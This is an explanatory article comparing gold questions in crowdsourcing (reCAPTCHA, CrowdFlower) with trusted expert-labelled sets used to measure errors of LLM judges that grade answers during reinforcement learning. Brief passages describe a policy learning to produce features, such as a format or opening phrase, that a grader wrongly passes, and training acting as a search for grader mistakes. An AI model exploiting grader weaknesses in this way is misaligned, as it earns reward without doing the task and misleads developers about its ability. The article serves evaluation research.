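# Gold questions in crowdsourcing and what they teach about checking automated graders

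## What are gold questions, and how do they resemble trusted labels for an automated grader?

A gold question is a task whose correct answer is already known to the person who sets it. People who post work on crowdsourcing platforms mix gold questions with ordinary tasks to judge how far they can rely on workers they don't know. Developers of language models now face a similar problem with the programs that grade a model's answers during training. They check these programs by comparing their verdicts with experts' labels on a small set of answers.

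### The requester's problem

Crowdsourcing offers work to a large group of people through an open call. In the standard terms, set out in *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018), a *requester* submits tasks to a platform and *workers* complete them for money or some other reward. *Making Better Use of the Crowd* (Wortman Vaughan, 2018) describes how this works on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the platform researchers used most at the time. The requester posts small tasks, states the pay in advance, and may admit only workers with, say, a 97% approval rate on earlier jobs. Workers pick the tasks they want, and the requester then approves the work and pays.

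Suppose a requester asks crowd workers which of 20,000 web pages contain profanity. The answers come back quickly, but some are wrong. Some workers make honest mistakes, and others put in little effort because they have no incentive to do more. Checking every answer would mean doing the whole job again, and the requester hired the crowd to avoid that expense.

A worker's record on earlier jobs helps only so far. Records are hard to keep for anonymous workers, as Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, point out, and the earlier tasks may have had little in common with the present one. The alternative is to plant tasks with known answers in the present job. Liu and his co-authors use the term "control items"; CrowdFlower, a commercial platform, spoke of "gold data". If a worker labels 200 pages, 20 of them gold, and gets 19 of the 20 right, the requester has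 some reason to trust the other 180 answers. The reasoning holds only if the worker treats the gold pages like the rest, so the requester does not reveal which they are. (Statisticians have also found ways to score workers with no known answers at all, from how often they agree with one another.)

### reCAPTCHA, the simplest case

A CAPTCHA asks a website's visitors to type distorted characters to show that they are human. *reCAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, 2008) used this typing to transcribe old books and newspapers. Optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts images of print into text, failed on about 20% of the words in older, faded prints. People could read most of those words, but professional transcribers were expensive.

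The system ran two OCR programs over each scanned page. If the programs read a word differently, or the word was missing from an English dictionary, the system marked it suspicious. It then showed the suspicious word to a visitor next to a "control word" whose spelling it already had, with both words distorted and in random order. In the paper's illustration, the unknown word is "morning" and the control word is "overlooks". If a visitor typed "overlooks" correctly, the system treated them as human and recorded their answer for the other word as a plausible reading.

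The parts of reCAPTCHA correspond to those of a paid job. The visitor is the worker, and its operators are the requester. "Overlooks" is the gold question, and "morning" is the ordinary task. The visitor's reward is entry to the website. The case is simple because each visitor answers exactly one item of each kind, whereas a paid worker may answer hundreds.

Typing one control word correctly is weak evidence that a visitor read the other word correctly, so the system pooled several visitors' readings. Each human reading counted as one vote and each OCR reading as half a vote, and a spelling needed 2.5 votes to be accepted. Two people and one OCR program that agreed were therefore enough, and two human answers settled 67.87% of the words. If the first three people agreed with one another but with neither program, the system accepted their spelling and also made the word a control word for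 later visitors, so the crowd's own answers produced new gold questions. To get a false control word added, an attacker would have had to pass three different control words first, and von Ahn and his co-authors put a random guesser's chance of that at 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>.

They tested reCAPTCHA on 50 articles from the *New York Times* archive, 24,080 words in all. It got 216 words wrong, an accuracy of 99.1%, while a standard OCR program got 3,976 wrong, an accuracy of 83.5%. The 99.1% is for the whole system, including voting and automatic correction of common typing errors, so it does not measure how much the control word contributed. Two professionals had transcribed the articles to provide the standard of comparison. Their transcription originally contained 189 errors, almost as many as reCAPTCHA's, which shows that a "correct" answer in this field is one that somebody has decided to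 accept as correct.

### A grader that is itself a program

When a developer trains a language model (the *policy*) to solve mathematics problems, a second language model (the *machine grader*) can mark each answer as correct or incorrect, usually by comparing it with a reference solution. A machine grader that is a language model is often called an "LLM judge". Its marks serve as the training reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes this loop of answer, automatic check and binary reward as the dominant way to train models in mathematical reasoning, and says its main appeal is that no person has to label anything.

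A widely used training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, shows what a mark does. The policy writes a group of answers to one problem. Each answer then receives a score:

score = (its own mark − the group's average mark) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If the grader passes two answers out of eight, each of the two scores about +1.73 and each of the other six about −0.58. If one of the two passes is a mistake, the wrong answer gets the same +1.73 as the right one. Gupta and Joshi (2026) observe in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of grader errors, that the method amplifies whatever the grader accepts.

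The developer is in much the same position as the requester. A training run uses far more marks than experts could check, but the developer can have them label, for example, 200 of the policy's answers. Those answers and their labels form a *trusted set*. *Anchoring* means using the trusted set to estimate the grader's errors, correct figures that depend on its verdicts, or limit the damage the errors cause, for instance by refusing to train with a grader that passes too many wrong answers.

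Real trusted sets are often about this size, and developers do not always draw them at random. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) worked with problems whose answers are matrices, equations and other expressions with many equivalent forms. They collected 168 cases in which math-verify, a rule-based checking program, and o3, an OpenAI model, disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference. By human judgement, o3 was right in 94.05% of them, and the group chose it to grade their evaluations. This result is a good reason to prefer o3 to math-verify on such material, but it is little evidence of how often either one errs, because the set leaves out every answer on which the two agreed, rightly or wrongly.

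Other graders give scores rather than just a pass or a rejection. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) compares an LLM judge's scores with those one subject expert had given to 100 answers on a scale from 0 to 5. Averaged over three runs, the judge matched the expert's score exactly in 55% of cases and came within one point in 91.66%. Because only one expert scored the answers, some of the disagreements may be the expert's mistakes.

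### Counting a grader's errors

A grader can pass a solution it should reject (a *false positive*) or reject one it should pass (a *false negative*). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives an example of each from mathematics training. One problem asked for the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, which is −50. The policy miscopied the problem and produced a malformed solution, but an LLM judge passed it. Another problem had the answer 448/15625. The policy wrote the equivalent decimal, 0.028672, and a rule-based checker rejected it because the checker expected a fraction.

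The trusted set lets the developer count both. Here are invented counts for the 200 answers:

| | Grader passes | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts say correct | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Experts say incorrect | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that the grader passes, here 108 of 120, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects, here 56 of 80, or 70%. Converting each row to percentages (90% and 10% in the upper row, 30% and 70% in the lower) gives the grader's *confusion matrix*, which shows how often the grader returns each verdict for each true answer. For the judge with scores from 0 to 5, the matrix would have six rows and six columns. Confusion matrices predate machine graders and appear in the crowdsourcing literature that Wortman Vaughan surveys, where they describe workers.

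A single agreement figure leaves out most of this. The grader in the table agrees with the experts on 164 answers, or 82%. A useless grader that passed every answer would still agree with them on 60%, with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

With the two rates in hand, the developer can correct the grader's overall pass rate. The grader passes 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the incorrect ones, so

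share passed = 0.9 × share correct + 0.3 × (1 − share correct)

and solving for the share correct gives

share correct = (share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this formula, from a 1978 method for medical screening tests, to LLM judges. Their running example uses the same 90% and 70%. Suppose the policy moves on to harder problems and the grader passes 48% of 10,000 new answers. The formula gives (0.48 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 30%, so the raw pass rate makes the policy look much better than it is. Lee and colleagues show that, at these error rates, the raw pass rate is too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above.

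The correction fixes the average but not the individual verdicts. Of the 4,800 answers that the grader passed, 2,100 are wrong, and the formula does not identify which ones. That is acceptable if a developer only wants to report the policy's accuracy, but training on the verdicts would reward those 2,100 wrong answers. The correction also assumes that the sensitivity and specificity measured on the 200 labelled answers still hold for the 10,000 new ones, which may well be false if the new problems are harder.

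If the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, the denominator, 0.60, is also the factor by which those errors shrink the training signal, according to Gupta and Joshi. If the errors depend on something else about the answer, such as its format or a particular opening phrase, the policy can learn to produce that feature, and the developer can no longer use the factor to predict what will happen in training.

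Published error rates need some care because papers divide by different totals. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards* counts 168 false positives and 81 false negatives for an LLM judge on 500 problems and reports them as 33.6% and 16.2% of all 500 answers. The 81 false negatives were correct answers, so at most 419 answers were incorrect. The judge accepted 168 of those, so its specificity was at most about 60%. Gupta and Joshi repeat the two percentages without the denominator, and a reader could easily conclude that the specificity was 66.4%.

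### The two settings side by side

| | Crowdsourcing | Machine grading |
|---|---|---|
| Who is scored | A worker, often anonymous, one of many on the job | A machine grader, which may give every verdict in a training run |
| Who supplies the known answers | The requester; in reCAPTCHA, earlier users whose readings matched | Experts whom the developer asks to label a sample of answers |
| What is scarce | Each worker's answers: a gold question takes the place of a task the requester needs done | Expert labels; further verdicts from the grader cost little |
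| What happens after a bad score | The requester gives the worker's answers less weight, discards them or withholds pay | The developer corrects the reported figures, or changes or replaces the grader |
| Who gains by beating the check | The worker, who earns the same pay for less effort | Nobody earns anything, but training strengthens any output of the policy that the grader wrongly passes |

The last row leaves out a structural difference. Gold questions test the crowd worker, who also gains if the test is lax. A trusted set tests the machine grader, but the pressure on the grader's weak points comes from training the policy, and the trusted set does not score the policy.

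Despite the differences between crowd workers and machine graders, researchers have started to apply crowdsourcing methods to the graders. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) adapts methods that examine crowdsourced annotators' consistency and credibility and look for spam. It uses them to judge how far one can trust the decision of a panel of LLM judges on a single item. Whether a crowdsourcing finding carries over to machine graders depends on why it held for workers. It may have depended on something graders share with workers, such as a stable tendency to accept one kind of wrong answer, or on the workers being people, who want their pay, learn from experience and talk to one another. A developer can rerun a grader as often as needed without paying it a wage, but several graders may make the same mistakes, and training works as a search for those mistakes.

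## How did crowdsourcing platforms run gold questions, and how much did they help?

In *Programmatic Gold*, Oleson, Sorokin and colleagues (2011) describe in detail how their employer, the crowdsourcing company CrowdFlower, used gold questions. They also present a method for generating gold questions by computer and two experiments on how well the method worked.

### The procedure

A new worker on a CrowdFlower job first went through a training stage that contained only gold questions. Workers who passed moved on to the paid job, where the platform hid more gold questions among the ordinary ones. Once a worker had seen at least four gold questions, the platform computed

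accuracy = 1 − (gold questions missed / gold questions shown)

and updated it as the work went on. A worker whose accuracy dropped too low received a warning. The platform rejected workers who fell below a threshold, commonly 70%. With four gold questions shown, one miss leaves a worker at 75% and two misses leave 50%, so a second early mistake was enough.

After each wrong answer to a gold question, the worker saw the right answer and an explanation, and could contest the gold answer if it seemed wrong. The explanation revealed that the question was gold, but only after the worker had answered it.

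*Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) describes one such job, which CrowdFlower ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers judged whether the results of a product search matched the shopper's query, at 20 cents for 25 results. Before they could earn anything, they had to get through training on 20 gold results. After that, they judged five gold results for every 20 ordinary ones, so the requester already had the answers to a fifth of the questions. Of the 255 workers who came to the job, 149 did the training and 116 passed it. The gold questions therefore excluded 33 people directly. Another 106 left without doing the training, though some of them would probably have abandoned any job.

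### Choosing the gold

Oleson and colleagues give three rules for composing gold. The answers should be objective, the gold items should resemble the ordinary ones, and the correct answers should be spread evenly over the possible labels. Objective answers matter because a requester who tests workers on matters of taste will reject careful people. The gold items need to resemble the ordinary ones because a worker's score on gold is only useful if it predicts how well they do on the ordinary items.

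An even spread of answers is harder to justify, because it can make the gold items unlike the ordinary ones. Le and colleagues tested this conflict with workers who sorted search results into "Matching", "Not Matching", "Off Topic" and "Spam". For the query "iphone", an actual iPhone is "Matching" and an iPhone case is "Not Matching". Experts at the retailer had already judged the results, and 82.67% of those in the test set were "Not Matching", so gold items with evenly spread answers would not resemble them.

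Le and colleagues randomly assigned workers to five versions of the job, which differed only in the gold. The share of "Not Matching" answers in the gold was 8%, 23.3%, 47.3%, 56% or 84%. Individual workers did best when the gold resembled the real mix of answers. Their average accuracy rose from 69.0% in the 8% group to 79.0% in the 84% group. When the researchers combined five workers' judgments on each result by majority vote, the most evenly split gold did best, with 87.67% of results correct in the 47.3% group and 85% in the 84% group.

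Individual accuracy is a poor guide here. A worker who always answered "Not Matching" would have scored 82.67%, higher than the average worker in every group. Le and colleagues argue that workers infer from the feedback which answer is usually right and then lean towards it. This raises each worker's score when that answer is correct, but workers who all lean the same way miss the same exceptions, and a vote can't recover an exception that most of them missed.

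The experiment is modest evidence for the rule. Between 17 and 37 workers passed the training in each group, the two voting results differ by less than three percentage points, and the paper reports no significance test for that difference. The "uniform" gold was balanced only between the two main labels, with 7.3% of items labeled "Off Topic" and none labeled "Spam".

CrowdFlower's accuracy formula gives a stronger reason to spread gold questions evenly across the possible answers. Under that formula, a worker who always answers "Not Matching" scores 84% on the most skewed gold, enough to pass a 70% threshold, but only 47.3% on the even gold.

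Le's explanation mostly doesn't apply to a machine grader, which doesn't pick up a habit from the trusted set unless the developer puts trusted items into its prompt or trains it on them. The scoring argument still applies, but the developer doesn't need to balance the set as long as it has enough answers of both kinds, because reporting sensitivity and specificity separately already reveals a grader that passes everything.

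### Making gold by program

Writing gold by hand is slow. Somebody has to find each answer and explain it, and a small stock soon repeats itself, which helps workers to recognise it. Oleson and colleagues therefore generated most of their gold automatically, in three steps:

1. Audit the workers' answers and note which errors they make.
2. For each common error, write a *mutation*, a rule that alters a correct case so that it contains the error.
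3. Apply the mutation to many cases whose answers are already known.

Suppose workers have to decide whether a web page belongs to a given restaurant, and the audit finds that some accept any page with the right name without checking the address. The requester already has a list of restaurants correctly matched to their pages. The mutation changes the city in a restaurant's listing but keeps the name, so the correct answer changes from yes to no, and a worker who checks only the name will get it wrong. The same explanation (the name matches, but the city doesn't) applies to every item the mutation produces, so workers who miss one learn which specific mistake they made.

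In their first experiment, accuracy was 88% without gold and 99% with gold, whether people had written the gold or a program had generated it. In the second, accuracy was 83% with hand-made gold according to the paper's table, or 85% according to its text, and 92% with programmatic gold. The number of gold items people had to write fell from 511 to 10.

These are large effects, but CrowdFlower was testing its own product, and most of the accuracy figures come from audits of only 100 units of work. If every figure comes from 100 units, the 95% interval for the 11-point gain in the first experiment is about 4 to 18 points. For the 9-point gain in the second, it is about zero to 18, so the evidence that programmatic gold improves accuracy more than hand-made gold is weak, though the saving in labour doesn't depend on the audits.

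Gold questions can also help without teaching workers anything. Le and colleagues cite earlier work by Ipeirotis and others in which workers sorted films by rating and never learned which questions were gold. Weighting each worker's answers by their error rate on the gold questions raised accuracy from 95% to 99.8%.

### Showing workers their results

In these procedures, the explanation was a by-product of the test. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) makes explanation a central purpose of gold questions. In its "visible gold" method, workers receive detailed feedback immediately after every gold question, whether they did well or badly.

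Workers had to draw a box around every face in a photograph. The group used 140 photographs, ten for each number of faces from 1 to 14. They measured quality by *intersection over union*, the area shared by the worker's box and the correct box divided by the total area the two cover. A perfect box scores 100%, and a missed face scores zero. Without gold questions, the average score was 73.7%, and it was lower for photographs with more faces.

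After a gold photograph, the worker saw the correct boxes next to their own, a score for each, and the number of faces they had missed. Hettiachchi and colleagues compared this with several other standard remedies:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No gold, two fixed rates of pay | 73.7% |
| Pay set in advance by the number of faces | 69.1% |
| Low base pay, with a bonus for each face boxed correctly | 59.5% |
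| Photographs split into small jobs, faces first located by other workers | 71.7% |
| Photographs split into small jobs, faces located from the known answers | 67.5% |
| Each worker continues from the last worker's boxes | 55.6% |
| Visible gold, one photograph in five | 75.5% |
| Visible gold, revised design | 79.3% |

Only visible gold beat the baseline. The simple version added less than two points, and its timing made little difference to the overall average, which was also 75.5% when gold appeared only at the start. However, quality fell as workers continued if all the gold came at the start, while it held steady if gold kept appearing.

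The revised design improved results by 5.6 points on a base of 73.7, which the paper reports as about 7%. Gold photographs appeared often at the beginning (positions 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on) and later once in every twenty. A worker who failed one got another next. Workers saw a running accuracy score, good workers earned bonuses, and the system blocked workers who failed three times in a row and had a low average. Hettiachchi and colleagues introduced these changes together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Blocking the worst workers would raise the average even if nobody learned anything. The workers had already qualified for box-drawing, so the result may not hold for an unscreened crowd. All four authors did the work at Amazon, which owns Mechanical Turk.

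A machine grader normally carries nothing over from one item to the next, so it can't learn directly from feedback as a worker can. The developer has to read the items the grader missed and change its prompt, its criteria or the model itself.

### Planting errors for machine graders

Programmatic gold has a close equivalent in machine grading. A developer can insert a known mistake into a correct answer and check whether the grader flags it. These *planted-error items* take little work to make, and they show which kind of mistake the grader missed, whereas a sample of ordinary answers may contain few mistakes of the kind that matters.

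In one early use, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) compared how well language models and human contractors reviewed code that contained inserted bugs. The models caught many more of the bugs than the contractors, who spent a median of 50 minutes per task and sometimes lacked the domain knowledge they needed.

Machine graders did worse in more recent results. In *EngTrace*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) planted one defect in each of 120 sound solutions to engineering problems. Sixty defects changed a single digit in an intermediate value, and the other 60 misstated a rule or formula but left every number unchanged. Each LLM judge saw the altered and original steps separately, and got credit only if it flagged the altered step and not the original. Four judges labelled at most about a third of the misstated rules as errors. The best result was 33 of 60, even when the count included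 steps that a judge had put in a vague "other" category.

Human experts did far better on a related test. Gull and colleagues gave each of 15 engineers 30 problem templates to review and mixed in four with planted defects, without saying which. The engineers rejected the defective templates in all 60 readings. The judges saw different planted items, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. The test also shows that hidden gold is still useful for checking the experts who supply a trusted set.

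*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in medicine, of graders that score an answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria such as "advises the patient to see a doctor". The method is close to programmatic gold. The researchers drew up 13 types of medical error from the research literature, including wrong doses, missed drug interactions and fabricated evidence. They used a type for a given answer only if two models both classified it as applicable. A third model then inserted one error and left the rest of the answer unchanged, and a program and an LLM judge checked the alteration.

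The same grader then scored the original and altered answers separately. On all three medical benchmarks tested, the most common outcome was a tie. In one example, a hundredfold increase in a dose left the score practically unchanged. Farrow and colleagues gave each pair 1 if the original scored higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the altered answer scored higher, then averaged the results. A grader that missed every error would average 0.5, and the highest average on any of the three benchmarks was 0.599.

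Replacing the grading model didn't help much, since two others also tied more than half the time. The main problem was the rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain but can't list every wrong fact it might also include. When Farrow and colleagues added the error types to the rubric as explicit criteria, the grader caught 90.6% of the fabricated evidence and 61.8% of the wrong treatments. But it also flagged genuine studies as fabricated, especially ones published after its training data ended. A developer who learns from planted errors can therefore make a grader stricter without making it more accurate.

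For this reason, planted errors need clean copies beside them. Altered answers alone measure specificity (how often a grader rejects wrong answers) but not sensitivity (how often it accepts correct ones). In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), twelve language models reviewed a correct and a buggy version of each design, written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Across all the models, the reviewers missed only 59 of 1,368 buggy modules (about 4%) but rejected 325 of 1,368 correct ones (about 24%). A test made only of bugs would have made these reviewers look excellent. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) used 100 errors planted in scientific papers but, as it acknowledges, did not count false alarms.

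Other designs include the missing control. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) had AI systems review each paper four times, once clean and three times with planted errors ranging from subtle to blatant. It spread 12 errors over the three altered copies so that no copy contained an unnatural number of them. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) combines edits that should reverse a judge's verdict with harmless ones, such as a paraphrase or a new layout, that should not change it. *MAWILE* (2026), another tool for testing judges, adds a third measurement, how often a judge changes its verdict when shown the same item again. Without that figure, a developer could mistake an unstable judge's changes of verdict for responses to the edits.

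In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), one model wrote pairs of responses, one meant to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it, and another model judged the 493 valid pairs. Its verdict changed in the intended direction in 37.7% of them and in the opposite direction in 17.8%. Counting every change as a detection would have overstated the detection rate as 55.5%. Both models had only about seven billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about the graders that large developers use now.

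### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Mahmud's study has the cleanest comparison. It included two buggy versions of 42 of the designs. One had a real bug, from a language model's failed attempt to write the module. The other had a planted bug, made by a program that changed one thing in the correct code, such as an operator. All twelve reviewers saw both versions, along with the same correct one. They missed 28 of the 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of the 504 planted ones (1.8%), so a developer who relied on the planted bugs would have estimated the miss rate at about a third of its real value.

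Mahmud suggests that a mutation changes one visible symbol in otherwise sound code, while a model's own bug is in code that the model generated to look right. Machine graders mostly encounter the second kind of mistake, because the policy they grade is a language model.

An audit of a commercial product supports this. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) audited their own company's system, in which a language model answers questions by querying a database. A set of checks gives each answer a confidence score, and the system withholds answers that score too low. When they planted faults in correct answers, the system withheld every answer with a fault that the rule-based checks were built to catch, and 70% to 90% of those with a fault that the LLM-judge checks were built to catch. But it withheld only 43.7% of the answers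 that were wrong without a planted fault. These real failures were typically valid queries that answered a slightly different question, which no check was designed to catch.

In engineering, by contrast, the planted errors may have been harder to catch than the natural ones. Gull and colleagues had experts check 300 model solutions step by step. In solutions with correct final answers, the experts found 178 wrong steps, 175 of which were calculation slips. Misstated rules were so rare in these solutions that the group had to plant them to study them. The judges' poor score on misstated rules is therefore evidence of a weakness, but it can't be used to estimate how many faulty steps they would miss in ordinary use. That number would also depend on the material, since Gull and colleagues found that conceptual errors were more common on harder problems.

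The errors in a planted set may be easier or harder to spot than real errors of the same type, and the set may contain the types in the wrong proportions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* proposes a way to correct the proportions. If reviewers catch 10% of the planted errors of some type, one can assume that real papers contain ten times as many errors of that type as the reviewers report. The AI reviewers were worst at catching omissions, so omissions would need the largest correction. But that correction works only if the planted omissions are as hard to spot as real ones, which nobody has established.

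For simple material, a developer can directly check whether planted errors resemble real ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) collected 100 solutions in which a model had made a calculation error while multiplying, and found that nearly all of these exact errors also appeared among its artificial ones. The purpose was to train models to correct themselves, but the same count would work for a set of planted-error items. It requires deciding when two errors are the same, which is easy for a wrong digit and much harder for a bad diagnosis.

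Some of the machine studies leave out the audit, which is the first step in Oleson's programmatic gold. CrowdFlower's mutations copied mistakes that its workers were making on that job. Farrow and colleagues took their error types from published accounts of medical models' failures, and they concede that injected errors represent real output less well than natural ones. A developer can follow CrowdFlower by having experts read a sample of the policy's wrong answers, planting the mistakes they find, and reporting the results separately for each type. Because a grader's errors shift as the policy improves, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the grader on the policy's own outputs. The developer therefore has to repeat the audit during training, and planted items can supplement a labelled sample of real answers but can't replace it.

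### When the trusted label is wrong

A CrowdFlower worker who missed a gold question could reply that the gold was wrong. This protected the worker's pay and gave the requester free checks of the gold from people who had just looked closely at the item. Hettiachchi and colleagues count this as an advantage of visible gold, because workers who never learn which questions are gold can't object to a bad one. They suggest giving workers a button to flag faulty gold so the requester can remove it.

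A wrong label doesn't harm a machine grader or prompt a complaint from it, but it still makes the grader look worse or better than it is. Items with planted errors can also be mislabeled. If the restaurant in the earlier example belongs to a chain with a branch in the second city, the altered listing may be correct. Farrow and colleagues asked 12 clinicians to review 117 of the answers they had altered, with two clinicians reviewing each answer. In about a fifth of the reviews, the clinician thought the planted error would not change the diagnosis or treatment. The original answers may also contain mistakes, since nobody had verified that they were free of error.

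A few bad labels distorted the results of Mahmud's benchmark, which labeled a module as buggy if it failed a standard test program in simulation. Mahmud inspected the modules that had failed by a small margin and found six that worked correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six, out of 120, accounted for half of all the bugs that the reviewers had supposedly missed. Most reviewers also seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one code generator, but all of those misses came from three of these bad labels.

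The nearest thing to a complaint is graders disagreeing with the label. All twelve reviewers failed one module in the cleaned set. Mahmud found that its written specification didn't match the reference design, so the reviewers had been right to object. A developer can check for such errors routinely by running several different graders over the trusted set and sending an expert every item where most of them disagree with the label. The expert should make the final decision, because several graders can share a mistake, and should not know which answer came from the label and which from the graders.

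Venkat and Anjali went further and let a language model, GPT-5.4, overrule the reference. The benchmark they used marks an answer correct only if it returns the same data as a reference query, and some of the reference queries are wrong. The model decided each case based on the question, both queries and both results. This is quick, but it uses one machine grader to check another. To test the model's rulings, two people labelled ten of the answers and agreed with it on all ten, which is far too few to show that the rulings are reliable.

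Gull and colleagues relied on people, which cost more. Experts had to solve an instance of each problem by hand before they could see the official solution. Of the 504 results that could be compared, 459 came within 1% of the official value, and the other 45 needed explaining. Three LLM judges had already screened the problems, but in the first round a majority of the experts rejected 15 of the 147 templates that had passed. Certifying all 150 templates took six rounds. When the experts later disagreed about steps in the models' solutions, they settled those steps in a separate blind round.

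A developer who rechecks only the labels that a grader disputes will overrate the grader. Relying on crowd workers' complaints to find wrong gold causes the same bias, since a worker whose wrong answer matches the gold has no reason to complain. In the earlier example, the grader and the experts agreed on 164 of 200 labelled answers, or 82%. If a recheck of the 36 disagreements shows that the label was wrong in 10 of them, agreement rises to 174, or 87%. But if 8 of the 164 labels they agreed on are also wrong, the grader made the same mistakes as the experts, and its true score is 166, or 83%. To find such cases, the developer has to recheck a random sample of the agreements as well.

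## How many trusted items does it take to score a grader?

Under CrowdFlower's 70% threshold, a worker could miss one of the first four gold questions but not two. Four questions are too few to tell a careful worker from someone who is guessing. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers. For someone who is right with probability p on each question, independently of the others,

chance of passing = 4 × p³ × (1 − p) + p⁴

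Suppose a worker must answer at least three of four gold questions correctly to pass. A worker who guesses, with a 50% chance of being right on each question, passes with probability 4/16 + 1/16, or 31%. A worker who is right 90% of the time passes with probability 0.292 + 0.656, or 95%, so the rule rejects about one such worker in twenty.

With 19 questions, a worker needs 14 right. Guessing produces 2<sup>19</sup> = 524,288 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers, and 16,664 of them (11,628 + 3,876 + 969 + 171 + 19 + 1) contain 14 or more right answers. The guesser now passes about 3% of the time, and the worker with 90% accuracy fails less than 1% of the time. Workers close to the bar remain hard to classify. Someone with a true accuracy of 65%, who ought to fail, passes 56% of the time with four questions and 30% of the time with 19.

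CrowdFlower kept testing workers after the fourth question. This catches more guessers, but it also gives good workers more chances to fall below the required accuracy. If a platform applied the rule strictly after every gold question from the fourth to the sixth, it would reject anyone who missed two, since four out of six is only 67%. By the sixth question, it would have rejected 89% of the guessers and 11% of the workers who are right 90% of the time.

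A requester can also take the uncertainty into account directly, as Li and Liu (2015), in *Cheaper and Better*, do when they choose which workers to hire. For yes-or-no questions, their score for a worker is

(2 × accuracy − 1)² − 4 × variance of the accuracy estimate

A worker who gets three out of four right scores 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, the same as someone known to be guessing. A worker who gets 15 out of 20 right has the same 75% accuracy but scores 0.21, because the accuracy estimate is much more certain. In simulations with 31 workers and ten control questions, selecting workers with this method led to fewer than ten hires and more accurate results than hiring as many of the top scorers as the budget allowed. Accuracy improved as Li and Liu raised the number of control questions from 3 to 45.

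### Dividing a worker's time

More gold questions give a better score, but each one takes the place of a question the requester needs answered. Liu and colleagues worked out the best division for tasks with numerical answers, such as guessing prices. Their basic model is

answer = true value + worker's bias + random error

The bias is the same for every item a given worker answers, and the random error follows a normal distribution with variance σ². The simpler of their two methods, the *two-stage estimator*, works like this:

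1. For each worker, take the k control items and average the differences between the worker's answers and the true values. This average is the estimate of the worker's bias.
2. Subtract that bias from the worker's answers to the target items (the ones with unknown answers), then average the corrected answers of the r workers who answered each item.

The expected squared error is

(σ²/r) × (1 + 1/k)

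If the requester knew every worker's bias, averaging r answers would leave an error of σ²/r. Estimating the bias from only k control items multiplies that error by 1 + 1/k. Raising k shrinks this factor, but it also lowers r, because a worker with time for ℓ items answers only ℓ − k target items. The error is smallest when k is close to √ℓ. For a worker who answers 100 items, the exact optimum is 9 control items and 91 target items.

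The requester doesn't need exactly this number. According to the formula, using 4 or 20 control items instead of 9 raises the error by less than 8%, while using only one raises it by 65%. The optimum rises to 12 in 100 if workers differ only in how much their answers scatter, and to 15 if they differ in both scatter and bias. These optimums are all below the one in five that CrowdFlower used in the search job described earlier, but CrowdFlower's gold also trained workers and deterred careless ones, which the formula leaves out.

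The second method, the *joint estimator*, estimates all the biases and all the true values at once, so a worker's answers to target items also count towards the worker's score. Suppose two people price the same 50 items and one is consistently 10% above the other. Their biases must differ by 10%, whatever the real prices are. Their answers alone can't show whether one is too high or the other too low, so the requester still needs a few control items to fix the overall level. (The Dawid–Skene model of 1979 estimates the reliability of workers with no control items at all.)

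With n target items and n workers, the best number of control items per worker is now about ℓ/√n, where ℓ is the number of items each worker answers. If each worker answers 100 items, that is 5 control items for 400 target items and 1 for 10,000.

This saving depends on the right model. Liu and colleagues simulated biased workers and analysed their answers with a model that assumed no bias. The two-stage estimator's best number of control items stayed close to the prediction. The joint estimator needed almost half of each worker's answers to be on control items, and even then its error was much larger than the two-stage estimator's. If most workers guess low, their answers agree with one another, and under a model without bias, that agreement counts as evidence that the low values are correct.

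The group also tried both methods on two real datasets. In one, 155 students estimated the prices of 80 household items. In the other, 386 people predicted the point difference in 245 American football games, and the researchers took bookmakers' point spreads as the true values. Every student tended to guess too low, so correcting for bias mattered more than weighting the students by their precision. The football forecasters had no common bias but differed in precision, so weighting mattered more. The predicted numbers of control items fitted the football data well. They were too low for the price data, possibly because the model was slightly wrong, but using them would have reduced accuracy only slightly.

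Requesters who don't know which kind of crowd they have can use the control items to find out. Without those items, the students' answers would not have shown that the whole group was guessing low.

### What is scarce when the grader is a machine

A machine grader can judge every item in a trusted set and still get through its other work, so a developer doesn't need to divide the grader's time between control and target items. The square-root rule therefore doesn't carry over. The developer is short of expert labels, but can use the same set to score any number of graders.

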